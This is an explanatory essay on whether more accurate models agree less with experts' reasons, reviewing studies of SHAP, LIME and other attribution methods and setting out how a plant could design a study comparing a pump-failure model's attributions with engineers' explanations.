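The best-known evidence that a more accurate model can agree less with people comes from work on photographs. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared people with 84 neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three datasets recorded which parts of a picture people rely on and how they use them. Agreement with people fell systematically as the networks' accuracy rose.

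The trade-off between accuracy and agreement seen in 2022 came from how people had trained those networks, and accuracy did not require it. Fel and colleagues also developed the "neural harmonizer", a training routine that brings a network closer to human strategies, and it raised both accuracy and agreement. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the finding and says it holds in three datasets, but these appear to be the original three, so this isn't an independent confirmation.

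Bang and colleagues found no such rule among their 195 ImageNet classifiers. Some very accurate classifiers agreed poorly with the boxes people had drawn around the objects, and some that agreed well were inaccurate. These inaccurate classifiers may have used the right part of a picture in the wrong way. If every apple in the training photographs is red, a classifier may recognise apples by colour alone, and its attributions will still fall on the apple.

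Their results also suggest how a comparison can create an apparent trade-off between accuracy and agreement. Transformers, a newer type of network, scored lower on agreement than convolutional networks. But transformers process an image in patches, so the explainer often highlights rectangular blocks, which changes the score regardless of what the network relies on. If the most accurate networks in a collection are mostly transformers, agreement will seem to fall as accuracy rises, even if all the networks rely on the same parts of the image. It is unclear whether this affected the 2022 result. Comparing networks of a single type would avoid the problem.

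Bang and colleagues tested whether networks that agree more with people cope better with unfamiliar data, which would be a reason to prefer them. They had each network learn the categories of a second image collection from one example per category. Agreement on ImageNet did not predict which networks did well. But the new images were small and usually showed a single object, so finding the right part of the picture may not have mattered much.

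Language models show no consistent pattern either. For the T-FIX benchmark, Havaldar and colleagues used a language model to draft criteria for seven tasks, then worked with ten specialists, who left about 90% of them unchanged. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes rapid progression more likely. Another language model then split each explanation into claims, gave no credit to claims without a basis in the data, and graded the rest 1, 0.5 or 0 for how fully they met a criterion. The average grade is the explanation's alignment score.

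Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models on 100 cases per task, and most correlations between alignment and accuracy were small or insignificant. With 100 cases, they had an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so they could have missed a weak correlation.

Their power calculation treats each case as a data point, which means that the correlations show whether a model's explanation is better when its answer is right. A team choosing a model has a different question, namely whether the more accurate model gives better explanations. The published averages allow a rough answer. These are the figures for the two tasks closest to predicting a breakdown, with the simplest prompt:

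| | Sepsis: accuracy | Sepsis: alignment | Cardiac arrest: accuracy | Cardiac arrest: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.7% | 0.355 | 67.7% | 0.529 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 0.425 | 61.2% | 0.539 |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.4% | 0.410 | 58.5% | 0.522 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.8% | 0.376 | 45.4% | 0.675 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 0.511 | 40.8% | 0.315 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.8% | 0.562 | 38.5% | 0.337 |

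For sepsis, the most accurate model has the lowest alignment and the least accurate has the highest. The rank correlation between accuracy and alignment is −0.77 for sepsis but +0.54 for cardiac arrest. The sepsis result is weak evidence of a trade-off, because a random ordering of six models would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in ten, and there were seven tasks. The sepsis accuracies also span only six points, about the size of their standard errors.

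T-FIX grades the explanations a language model writes, which may not be the reasons it used. Its results might not apply to a pump model's attributions.

### Simulations in which accuracy helps

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy and agreement rose together. They generated 81 datasets from their own formulas, so they knew exactly how each input affected the outcome. The datasets differed in the number of inputs, the strength of the correlations between them, and the number of squared terms and interactions in the formula.

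They scored SHAP on direction and strength. For direction, they raised or lowered one input and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. For strength, they ranked the inputs by average absolute SHAP value, once for the trained model and once for the true formula, and calculated the rank correlation.

They trained models in four accuracy bands, from 70–75% to 85–90%, by varying the settings and the amount of training data. The direction score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.104 with each five-point increase in accuracy. An engineer who knew the true formula would therefore have agreed more with the more accurate models, at least about direction.

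Even with the best model for each dataset, the strength score was high on average but fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the true relationships.

The simulations differ from a plant in two ways that favour the more accurate model. The test data followed the same formula as the training data, so a model could not gain accuracy from a coincidence that would later disappear. The formula also used only inputs available to the model. In a pump, the cause is often something like wear, which nobody measures directly. A model can then become more accurate by combining several indirect signs, and if an engineer has named only one of them, the more accurate model will match her explanation less well.

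None of the industrial studies above shows agreement falling as accuracy rises. Of the three bearing networks, the best-aligned one also recognised the most genuine faults, and in medicine, making a cancer model respect clinicians' expectations did not measurably reduce its accuracy. These comparisons involve very few models, so they can't rule out a conflict between accuracy and agreement in other plants, and an example of one is easy to construct with two sensors.

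### Two sensors that measure the same wear

Suppose that a vibration reading $V$ and a temperature reading $T$ each equal the bearing's wear $W$ plus random noise. The two noise terms are independent and have the same variance, $\sigma^2$. A model has to predict the repair cost, which is 4 times the wear:

$$V = W + e_V, \qquad T = W + e_T, \qquad \text{cost} = 4W$$

Model A uses vibration alone and predicts $4V$. Its error is $4e_V$, with a variance of $16\sigma^2$. Model B predicts $2V + 2T$. Its error is $2e_V + 2e_T$, with a variance of $4\sigma^2 + 4\sigma^2 = 8\sigma^2$, half of model A's, because the two sensors' errors partly cancel. For example, if the wear is 10 and the sensors read $V = 11$ and $T = 9$, model A predicts 44 and model B predicts 40, which is correct.

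Now measure everything from its average and take a pump on which both sensors read 1. Both models predict 4. Model A attributes 4 to vibration and 0 to temperature, while model B attributes 2 to each. If the engineer names only vibration, her list is (1, 0). Her cosine similarity with model A is 1.00, and with model B it is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}} = 0.71$$

Adding more sensors of this kind makes the model more accurate but lowers its agreement with the engineer, even though every model relies on the same wear. With $k$ such sensors, a model that weights them equally has an error variance of $16\sigma^2/k$, and its attributions have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the explanation of the engineer, who names only one sensor. With four sensors, the error variance is a quarter of its one-sensor value and the cosine similarity is 0.50.

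This result depends on which sensors the engineer names. If she names both, model B matches her perfectly and model A scores 0.71, so the conflict disappears without any change to the models.

The agreement scores also depend on how SHAP treats unknown readings. For the scores above, SHAP averaged over all pumps. If it instead averages over similar pumps, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.8, a temperature of 1 implies an expected vibration of 0.8. Temperature then gets credit even in model A, which never uses it. Model A's attributions become 2.4 for vibration and 1.6 for temperature, while model B's stay at 2 each. The engineer's agreement with model A drops to 0.83, which removes more than half of the gap between the models.

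A simpler remedy is to compare groups of related sensors. If vibration and temperature both count as signs of bearing wear, each model attributes 4 to that group. The engineer's choice, vibration, is in the same group, so both models now match her perfectly. If grouping the sensors removes the gap between two models, redundant sensors caused the gap.

Someone has to choose the groups before seeing the attributions, because large enough groups make any two lists agree. Grouping also hides how differently the models respond when a sensor fails. If the vibration sensor reads one unit too high, model A's prediction is 4 too high and model B's is 2 too high.

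Correlated inputs were also the main source of mismatches in Wang and colleagues' simulations. Disagreement is less likely when inputs are independent. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated credit scores from a simple formula with four independent inputs and trained five types of model, all with low error. Every model ranked the same two inputs first and second. Two of the five reversed the order of the last two inputs, whose true importances were 25 and 24. These differences would barely affect a comparison with an expert on this dataset, though Li presents them as a warning against relying on a single explanation.

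### A shortcut that the test data shares

A model can also score higher through a coincidence that the test data shares, as with the coloured squares in the first section. Bang and colleagues produced the same effect with photographs of faces. They trained one network on photographs in which people with black hair were usually smiling and people with blond hair usually weren't, and another on photographs without this pattern:

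| | Trained without the pattern | Trained with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test photographs with the pattern | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy on test photographs without it | 92.4% | 66.2% |
| Most important pixel on the mouth | 26.3% | 0% |

A team with only the first set of test photographs would have found that the model that agreed less with people about what a smile looks like was slightly more accurate. But that model was right only 15% and 47% of the time on the hair and smile combinations that were rare in training.

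Low agreement doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut. The other network's most important pixel was outside the mouth in almost three quarters of the photographs, often because the network used the cheeks or eyes, which also change when somebody smiles.

In a plant, the maintenance crew might create the coincidence. Suppose technicians take extra readings from any pump that sounds wrong. The number of readings per day would then predict failure well, because it reflects their suspicion that something is wrong. Engineers wouldn't list it as a sign of a worn bearing, but a model that uses it would be more accurate than one that doesn't when both are tested on data from the same records.

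The team can test this by running both models at a new site where readings follow a fixed schedule. If the less aligned model is no longer more accurate there, its advantage probably came from the shortcut. Both models may get worse because the pumps are different, so the team should look at the gap between them. If there is no second site, the team can blank out the suspicious input and measure how much the existing model's accuracy drops.

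### Reasons that involve two readings at once

An engineer might say, "The motor current is too high for this flow." If a researcher records only "motor current", the recorded reason will match a crude model that uses current alone better than a more accurate model that also uses flow.

Suppose current and flow can each be high or low, independently and equally often. At high flow, current does not affect the risk of failure. At low flow, high current puts the risk 20 points above average and low current puts it 20 points below. A model that can only add up separate effects will average these effects, adding 10 points for high current and subtracting 10 for low current, whatever the flow.

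For a pump with high current and low flow, the additive model attributes 10 points to current and none to flow. A model that has learned the true pattern attributes 15 to current and 5 to flow, because SHAP divides the joint effect equally. Against a reference that contains only current, the additive model scores 1.00 and the more accurate model scores 0.95. If the researcher had included both readings with equal weight, the scores would be 0.71 and 0.89.

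To test whether an interaction is responsible, one can raise the current from low to high at each flow and rerun the models. The additive model's predicted risk rises by 20 points at both flows. The better model's rises by 40 points at low flow and doesn't change at high flow. The engineer can answer the same question about a real pump ("How much would a higher current worry you at this flow?"), and her answer includes the information missing from the list.

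### A different type of model

More accurate models often belong to a different family, such as boosted trees instead of logistic regression, and switching families can change the attributions even when the predictions stay the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) compared pairs of models that gave identical yes-or-no predictions across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Attributions agreed much more between models from the same family than between models from different families. In the paper's example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but one gives most weight to prior convictions and the other to age.

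Interactions are part of the reason. For a linear model with weights $w_j$, when SHAP averages over all cases, the score of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the input's average. The score for motor current can't depend on the flow, because the flow doesn't appear in the formula. In a tree-based model it can.

Two models with identical yes-or-no predictions can still estimate very different risks. If one model puts a pump's risk of failure at 51% and another puts it at 99%, both predict failure. If two models gave the same risk for every possible set of readings, their SHAP values would also be the same, even if the models came from different families, as long as SHAP averaged over the same data. The disagreements therefore reflect differences in the models' risk estimates that don't show up in their yes-or-no predictions.

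A model's family doesn't determine how well it agrees with experts either. Bang and colleagues' three smile detectors were copies of the same network, and all were 92% or 93% accurate, but they differed greatly in how often they relied on the mouth.

Training several models of each family to different levels of accuracy can separate the effects of model family and accuracy. If agreement with the engineers differs between trees and linear models but doesn't change with accuracy within each family, accuracy isn't the cause. A quicker test is to train the tree model on less data until it is only as accurate as the linear one. If its attributions still disagree with the engineers' explanations, the model family is the more likely cause.

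### When the expert is wrong or has different data

Finally, the more accurate model may have learned something the engineer doesn't know. For example, the model might give the most weight to motor current, while she ranks it last because she has never seen it change before a bearing failed. More historical data can't fully settle whether the model is right, because a coincidence in the records may make current look useful.

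A physical trial can test whether bearing damage raises the pump's current. The plant could fit test pumps with bearings damaged to different degrees, run them at the same flow and speed, and have someone who doesn't know which bearings are damaged measure the current. If the current rises with the damage, the engineer was wrong about the pump. If it doesn't, the model was probably relying on a proxy. The trial should cover the kind of damage that occurs in service, since a cut made in a workshop may not behave like gradual wear.

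Sometimes the engineer would agree with the model if she had the same data. The model might receive the current a thousand times a second, while her screen shows an hourly average. In that case, the plant should show her the detailed readings and ask for her reasons again before she sees the attributions. If she then mentions the current, the disagreement came from her display.

The engineer may also use information that the model doesn't have. If one of her three main reasons is a grinding noise and there is no microphone, the top-3 overlap can't exceed 67% for any model. Adding a microphone and retraining the model would show whether the noise improves its predictions. Until then, the comparison should include only signs that both the engineer and the model could have used, and list the signs unavailable to the model separately.

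### Searching for an accurate model that experts accept

Many models usually reach nearly the same accuracy, and such a group is called a Rashomon set. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each of their datasets, all within three percentage points of one another, and compared their SHAP rankings. In one dataset with 20 inputs, the same input ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. Ranks usually varied less, by an average of about a tenth of the number of inputs. But where they vary widely, a team can choose a model that fits its engineers' reasons and lose little accuracy.

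*Diverse Explanations from Data-driven and Domain-driven Perspectives for Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends this kind of search and gives an example from materials science. The researchers trained a neural network on simulated metal nanoparticles, with an average error of 0.03. They then looked for other networks with an error below 0.0315, or less than 5% higher. From this set, a scientist could pick a network that relied more on a structural feature associated with harder particles.

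In the two-sensor example, a small loss of accuracy can greatly increase agreement with the engineer. Model A matches the engineer perfectly but has twice model B's error variance, which few plants would accept. Suppose instead that the plant tolerates 10% more error variance than model B has. It can then move the weights from 2 and 2 to about 2.63 and 1.37, which keeps the predictions unbiased and raises the cosine similarity with the engineer from 0.71 to 0.89. This works because, near the best model, changing the weights affects the attributions much more than the accuracy.

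Restricting a model's inputs more drastically can reduce its accuracy further. The nanoparticle researchers also trained random forests on five sets of inputs, each chosen to suit a particular kind of user. Four fitted the data well. The fifth did not fit well; it had only three inputs, chosen for manufacturers who wanted only inputs they could use in production.

When a team chooses a model because its attributions agree with engineers' explanations, that agreement is no longer evidence that the model is right. The same is true of an explainer chosen this way. If all the candidate models depend on the same shortcut, the search will select the one whose attributions show it least. The team should therefore test the chosen model on new data, just as it would have tested the rejected model.

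Agreement with experts also need not decide which model to use. Bang and colleagues point out that if people will be wearing masks, a smile detector that relies on the mouth is a poor choice, even though most people would look there first. A plant about to replace its vibration sensors might likewise prefer the model that relies less on them.

### What if the rejected model had found something?

Engineers who discarded every model that contradicted them would never learn anything from their models. Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), who worked on explainable predictive maintenance for electric vehicles, metro trains, steel plants and wind farms, make a similar point in *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?* They argue that an explanation that presents what the field already knows is closer to confirmation than to explanation, and that new knowledge may conflict with what experts believe. They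 want explanations that people can check against existing knowledge and contest. The paper proposes this as a requirement for future methods and doesn't describe a case in which a model was right and the engineers were wrong.

The objection is strongest when the disagreeing model is clearly more accurate on data from other sites, because that accuracy is evidence in its favour. When the two models are equally accurate, the data doesn't favour either one, and using the engineers' choice for daily alarms loses little. The rejected model's attributions can still help engineers decide what to investigate. Wang and colleagues recommend using attributions this way, as hypotheses to test by other means. They reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME in business research and found that 42.5% had instead treated the attributions as evidence about the world.

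A plant can keep both models running and inspect the pumps on which they disagree. Suppose one model relies on vibration and the other on motor current. On most pumps the two readings rise together, so opening the bearing can't show which model is right. Pumps with high current but normal vibration are much more informative. If the plant opens several and finds worn bearings, the engineers have learned a new warning sign. If the bearings are sound, they have a reason to distrust the model that relies on current.

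Since inspections are expensive, it helps to know which disagreements justify one. Wang and colleagues found that when equally accurate models had similar SHAP rankings, those rankings also tended to match the true formula (correlation of 0.79 across datasets). Agreement between the models' predictions was almost uncorrelated with how well their rankings matched the formula (0.09). A disagreement is therefore more worth investigating if ten different models all rank motor current near the top than if only one does.

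In the simulations, however, there was no shortcut for all the models to learn. Ten models trained on the same maintenance records would also agree with one another if the technicians' extra readings had revealed the failures, so the plant should first check whether the models still agree on pumps with a fixed measurement schedule.

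## How to design an expert-agreement study

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers from the past decade. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", which left 253 papers, and read those by hand. Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the other 237 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of the whole collection. (A news story from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives 126.)

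The true share is probably higher, because the search terms didn't include "user study" or "expert interview". Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which one in five of 300 conference papers had tested with users. But many of the tests they found were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't say how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. In many, participants did little more than say whether they found the explanation explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse one.

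A plant that wants to compare its pump model with its engineers' reasons can do better by taking the following steps in order.

### Decide what the study tests

The study can test the model, the explainer or the display, but each test varies something different:

| What the study tests | What varies | What stays fixed | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model | Explainer, display, alarms | Agreement with engineers' reasons |
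| The explainer | The explainer | Model, alarms | Change in the prediction when they alter high-scoring inputs |
| The display | The display | Model, explainer, alarms | Engineers' decisions on alarms with known outcomes |

Choosing one row in advance prevents researchers from drawing the wrong conclusion from agreement with experts. The tissue-paper study, for example, treated that agreement as evidence that an explainer was accurate. Testing an explainer doesn't require engineers, so the remaining steps assume that the plant is testing its model.

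### Choose the alarms, and hide the outcomes

The engineers need to see false alarms and missed failures as well as justified alarms, so that the study can test whether agreement drops when the model is wrong. They also need to see near misses, meaning pumps that kept running although their predicted risk came close to the alarm threshold, because a small change in how the model weighs the readings would have triggered an alarm.

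A random sample would contain very few of these cases, so the researchers should take a fixed number from each group. Suppose they take 15 from each:

| | Past predictions | Shown to engineers | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no failure | 850 | 15 | 0.70 |
| Near miss | 50 | 15 | 0.50 |
| Justified alarm | 60 | 15 | 0.60 |
| False alarm | 25 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Missed failure | 15 | 15 | 0.20 |

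The simple average of agreement across the groups is 0.46. Weighting each group by its share of past predictions gives 0.67, which is the right figure for the plant's predictions as a whole. Neither average shows that agreement falls to 0.20 on the failures the model missed, so the study should also report agreement for each group.

The engineers shouldn't know how each case turned out. Once someone knows a pump failed, the warning signs look more obvious than they did at the time. The engineers also shouldn't have helped build the model. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts were far too confident that they understood explanation methods they had helped design.

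### Give the engineers the model's information and record their reasons first

Each engineer should see the readings that the model received, for the same period and in the same detail, so that a disagreement can't be due to a difference in the data. In a second round, the researchers can add information she would normally have, such as the sound of the pump, and see whether her reasons change.

The expert should write down her own prediction and reasons before she sees the model's prediction and attributions, because attributions can change people's reasons, as they did in the school-grades experiment.

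Sometimes an engineer will expect no failure where the model predicts one, so her reasons and the attributions will support different answers. The researchers can avoid this by also asking every engineer, for every pump, "What is the strongest evidence that this pump will fail?"

Longer written reasons may not describe her judgement any better. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The researchers then adjusted a language model to imitate each expert's scores, giving it the expert's professional background alone, the background and the expert's stated criteria, or both of these and the expert's reasoning on example proposals. Compared with using the background alone, adding the criteria made the model match the scores less often for seven experts, more often for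 one and equally often for one. Adding the reasoning gave the same split. On average, exact matches fell by about three percentage points with the criteria and five with the criteria and reasoning.

One explanation is that the experts couldn't put everything they knew into words. Another is that they filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so they may have been justifying scores they had given for other reasons. The language model was also fairly small and may have made poor use of the extra text. The experiment didn't involve attributions, but it is a good reason not to treat an engineer's written account as a complete record of how she decided.

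The plant should record engineers' reasons when they make each decision and check some of them later. If an engineer puts a pump's risk of failure at 60% and names temperature as her main reason, the researchers can later show her the same pump's data with the temperature changed to normal. If she still says 60%, temperature probably wasn't her main reason.

They should also repeat some alarms unchanged after a few weeks, without telling her. Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The others moved by one point. (That percentage is exactly three in eight, and the shares that rose and fell are also whole eighths, so the check may have covered very few scores.)

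### Fix the rule for turning words into inputs

An engineer may write that a pump "runs hot", while the model has separate inputs for the temperatures of the bearing, the motor and the oil. Someone has to decide which one she meant. If the researchers decide after seeing the attributions, they can pick whichever temperature the model used.

This makes agreement much easier to reach. Suppose the model has eight inputs, three of them temperatures, and the researchers count a match whenever any temperature is among the three inputs with the highest attributions. A random ranking would match 82% of the time. If the researchers had chosen bearing temperature beforehand, a random ranking would match only 38% of the time.

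The researchers should write the rule for matching the engineer's phrases to model inputs before anyone computes attributions, and two people should apply it independently. Phrases that fit no input, such as "sounds rough", need their own category, because assigning them to the nearest input would create agreements or disagreements that the engineer never expressed.

The rule also has to specify how to combine columns, because a model's inputs often don't correspond one-to-one with things an engineer would name. Suppose vibration enters the model as three columns, with SHAP values of 4, 3 and 3, and temperature as a single column with a value of 6. Temperature ranks first among the individual columns, but vibration ranks first when its values are added up to 10. The same applies to a category such as seal type, which usually becomes one yes/no column for each type. Hwang, Bell and colleagues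 (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, add up the scores of a category's columns before judging how much the category matters.

One study's main finding is that even the way a single numeric feature is coded can change its rank. The study used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Grouping ages into ranges and retraining the model moved age by as many as 20 places in the SHAP ranking for some people. Because retraining changed the model, some of this movement may reflect a real change in how the model used age.

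In another experiment, they kept the model fixed and only replaced each age given to the explainer with the median age of its range. For one person, the SHAP value of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first place to fifth. An expert who had named age as the main reason would have agreed with the first explanation and disagreed with the second, although both described the same model. A plant that groups a pump's running hours into ranges could have the same problem, so it should choose the coding before the comparison and use it for both the model and the explainer.

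### Use several explainers, and choose the main one in advance

Explainers often disagree about the same model. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one explainer for a prediction and 21 had run into disagreements. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up study with 24 data scientists, participants either settled such disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite explainer, or didn't know how to settle them.

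Explainers can disagree widely with one another. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) applied several explainers to a language model on five text datasets. LIME and Integrated Gradients had an average Kendall's tau between 0.11 and 0.29, depending on the dataset. Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP based on it agreed better, at 0.39 to 0.55. Near-ties among unimportant words may have lowered all of these figures, but an engineer could still agree with one explainer and not with another.

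Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between explainers to settings that users rarely see, such as the value SHAP substitutes for an unknown reading or the baseline Integrated Gradients starts from. Two explainers with different settings may both be right about the model because they measure different things.

The plant should choose its main explainer by a test of faithfulness before measuring agreement, and then report the scores for every explainer it tries. If three explainers get agreement scores of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.21, it should report all three, not just the highest. Neely and colleagues recommend trying various explainers and having people check whether the results fit human intuition. That may be a suitable way to find an explanation people like, but it is not a suitable way to test the model.

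Agreement among explainers doesn't show that a model avoids shortcuts, because developers can train a model to produce that agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a network with an added reward for agreement between two explainers. On housing data, the share of input pairs that two other explainers, SmoothGrad and LIME, ranked in the same order rose from 56% to 79%, while accuracy fell slightly. A network trained this way could still rely on a shortcut, and the explainers would then agree in attributing its predictions to that shortcut.

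### Looking at several explanations side by side

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing explanations of a random forest. The tool draws one grid for each of three explainers: LIME and two versions of SHAP (TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP). Each row is an input and each column is a range of values, so a cell might represent bearing temperatures between 60 and 70°C. A cell is red if readings in its range raised the score of the chosen class on average, and blue if they lowered it. A square inside the cell shows how many of the forest's if-then rules for that class cover the range.

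The grids make contradictions easy to spot. In a credit risk dataset, all three explainers agreed about the effect of having other instalment plans, but the rules showed the opposite effect. Neither is necessarily wrong, because the size of a square depends on the number of rules and not on how many cases they apply to. A range can therefore appear in many rules that rarely affect a prediction.

Three specialists tried the tool on weather data. All three agreed that they could identify the inputs behind a prediction, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The only meteorologist found it harder than the others did to connect the rules with the attributions. All three thought the tool would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but nobody tested this by giving them a bad model.

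The tool computes no agreement score, so users judge the match by eye. They are then supposed to use their knowledge of the subject to resolve contradictions, which can go wrong. *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026), an earlier paper on the same approach, gives an example from a model that classifies the movements of fishing vessels. According to TreeSHAP, a straight path counted against the class "forward movement", but KernelSHAP, LIME and the rules indicated the opposite. The researchers sided with the majority because a vessel moving forward normally travels in a straight line.

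That is true of vessels, but the forest may have learned something odd. The two versions of SHAP may also disagree because they fill in unknown inputs differently. A better check would be to straighten some of the recorded paths and see whether the forest's score for forward movement rises. In a plant, a display like this is most useful for discussing disagreements after the engineers have recorded their own reasons.

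### Add random attributions and a deliberately faulty model

The study should include random attributions as a chance baseline, but almost any model that gives weight to vibration will score higher than they do. The researchers should therefore also train a faulty model that appears sound, for comparison.

To build one, they can copy the maintenance records and plant a shortcut, for example by raising the room temperature by a few degrees before every failure. A model trained on this copy will learn to rely on room temperature, and it will be accurate on test data with the same shortcut. The researchers should confirm that its accuracy drops when they remove the shortcut, since otherwise it may not be using it. They then score both models against the same engineers' reasons. Two possible results are:

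| | Sound model | Faulty model | Random attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score detects the fault | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| The score misses the fault | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

In both cases the sound model scores three times as high as chance, so only the faulty model's score shows that the study could not have answered the plant's question in the second case.

The study also has to be large enough. If the gap between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 across alarms, the researchers need about 50 independent alarms for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.10. Planting more than one kind of fault also helps, because a score that detects a model's reliance on room temperature may miss its reliance on a proxy that engineers find sensible.

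### Keep some alarms for the final test

Researchers make many decisions, such as how many top inputs to compare, whether to take signs into account and how to word the mapping rule. If they make these decisions using the same alarms they report results on, they will tend to keep the choices that gave the highest score, as happened in the study of heart recordings.

Researchers should settle every design choice on a pilot set of perhaps 20 alarms, write those choices down, and then run the comparison once on alarms that nobody has used. The two sets should come from different pumps. Two alarms a week apart on the same pump may be almost identical, so putting one in each set would amount to testing on the pilot data.

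### Disagreement among experts limits the score

If engineers don't agree with one another, or with their own earlier answers, no model can agree perfectly with all of them. Suppose an engineer rates how strongly each reading suggests a failure, then rates the same readings again a month later. The correlation between her two sets of ratings measures her reliability. If it is 0.49, about 49% of the variance in her ratings comes from stable opinions and the rest is noise.

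Noise lowers the correlation with the model's attributions. If the noise is random, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_E \times R_M}$$

where $R_E$ is the expert's reliability and $R_M$ is the reliability of the attributions. With $R_E = 0.49$ and perfectly reliable attributions ($R_M = 1$), the square root is 0.7. A model that matched her stable opinions exactly would therefore reach a correlation of only 0.70. An observed correlation of 0.42 corresponds to 0.42/0.7 = 0.60.

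LIME can give different scores on a second run, so its reliability may be below 1. If it is 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.42/√(0.49 × 0.8) = 0.67.

This correction can easily mislead because it depends on an estimate of reliability, which is imprecise when there are few repeated ratings. With 20 repeated ratings, a reliability estimate of 0.49 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.77. The corrected correlation could then be anything from 0.48 to 1.7, even though a correlation can't exceed 1.

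The formula also assumes that the engineer's errors are unrelated to the model. If she saw the attributions first, her errors may be biased towards them, which would make the observed correlation too high, and the correction would raise it further. The formula doesn't apply to top-k overlap, which isn't a correlation. Even when the correction is sound, a study should report both figures, because 0.60 describes agreement with a hypothetical, perfectly consistent engineer, while the engineers on shift will agree with the model at 0.42.

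### When averaging hides two schools of practice

Averaging several engineers' ratings removes some of the noise. If three engineers' ratings differ only by random noise and each set has a reliability of 0.49, their average has a reliability of 3 × 0.49/(1 + 2 × 0.49) = 0.74. The observed correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.52 although the model hasn't changed, so a study that averages three engineers' ratings isn't directly comparable with a study that uses one engineer's.

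But engineers may also differ for lasting reasons. Suppose half of them learned to diagnose pumps by vibration and the other half by temperature, and they rate four readings from 0 to 4:

| | Vibration | Temperature | Motor current | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration school | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Temperature school | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |

The average puts motor current first, which no engineer does. A model with attributions in the same proportions as the average would have a correlation of 1.00 with it, but only 0.74 with either school. A model whose attributions matched the vibration school's exactly would have a correlation of only 0.74 with the average. The plant would therefore choose the first model, even though its attributions don't fully match any engineer's explanation.

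Correcting for unreliability makes this worse. The two schools' ratings correlate at only 0.10. If the researchers used that as the engineers' reliability, the corrected correlation would be 0.74/√0.10 = 2.3, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The formula doesn't apply here because the schools' disagreement isn't noise.

To find out whether there are separate schools, the researchers should compare every pair of engineers before averaging their ratings. If an engineer rates the repeated alarms as she did before but differently from her colleague, the difference is probably lasting. The researchers should then score the model against each school separately and ask why the schools differ, since one group may, for instance, work mostly on older pumps. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that experts can reasonably apply different standards, so their disagreements shouldn't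 always count as errors.

### Many judgements from a few engineers

If three engineers each explain 40 alarms, the study has 120 judgements, but they aren't independent. An engineer who always looks at vibration first will repeatedly agree with a vibration-based model.

If two agreement scores from the same engineer have a correlation of 0.2, the 120 judgements are worth about as much as

$$\frac{120}{1 + (40 - 1) \times 0.2} \approx 14$$

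independent ones. Extra alarms hardly help, because three engineers can never provide more than the equivalent of 15. Three more engineers with 40 alarms each would double the figure to 27. The loss is smaller when the researchers compare two models using the same engineers and alarms, since an engineer's habits affect both scores.

When calculating the error margin, researchers should allow for correlation between judgements by the same engineer, for example by resampling whole engineers instead of single judgements. Alarms from the same pump need similar treatment. With only three engineers, no statistical method can support broad conclusions about engineers in general, so the researchers should report each person's results and limit their claims to those three.

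### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. A comparison with experts also has to describe the experts' side. A study should report:

- whether it tests the model, the explainer or the display, and which decisions the researchers made before seeing the results
- how many experts took part, what experience they had, and whether they had worked on the model or with its developers
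- how the researchers chose the cases, with separate counts of justified alarms, false alarms, missed failures and near misses
- what information the experts had, and how it differed from the model's inputs
- the exact question the experts answered, and whether they had already seen the prediction, the attributions or the outcome
- the rule for turning experts' words into inputs, how often two people applying it agreed, and how many reasons fitted no input
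- how the model and the explainer coded each input, and how the researchers combined columns
- every explainer they tried, its settings (including what replaces an unknown reading), and how much its scores changed on a second run
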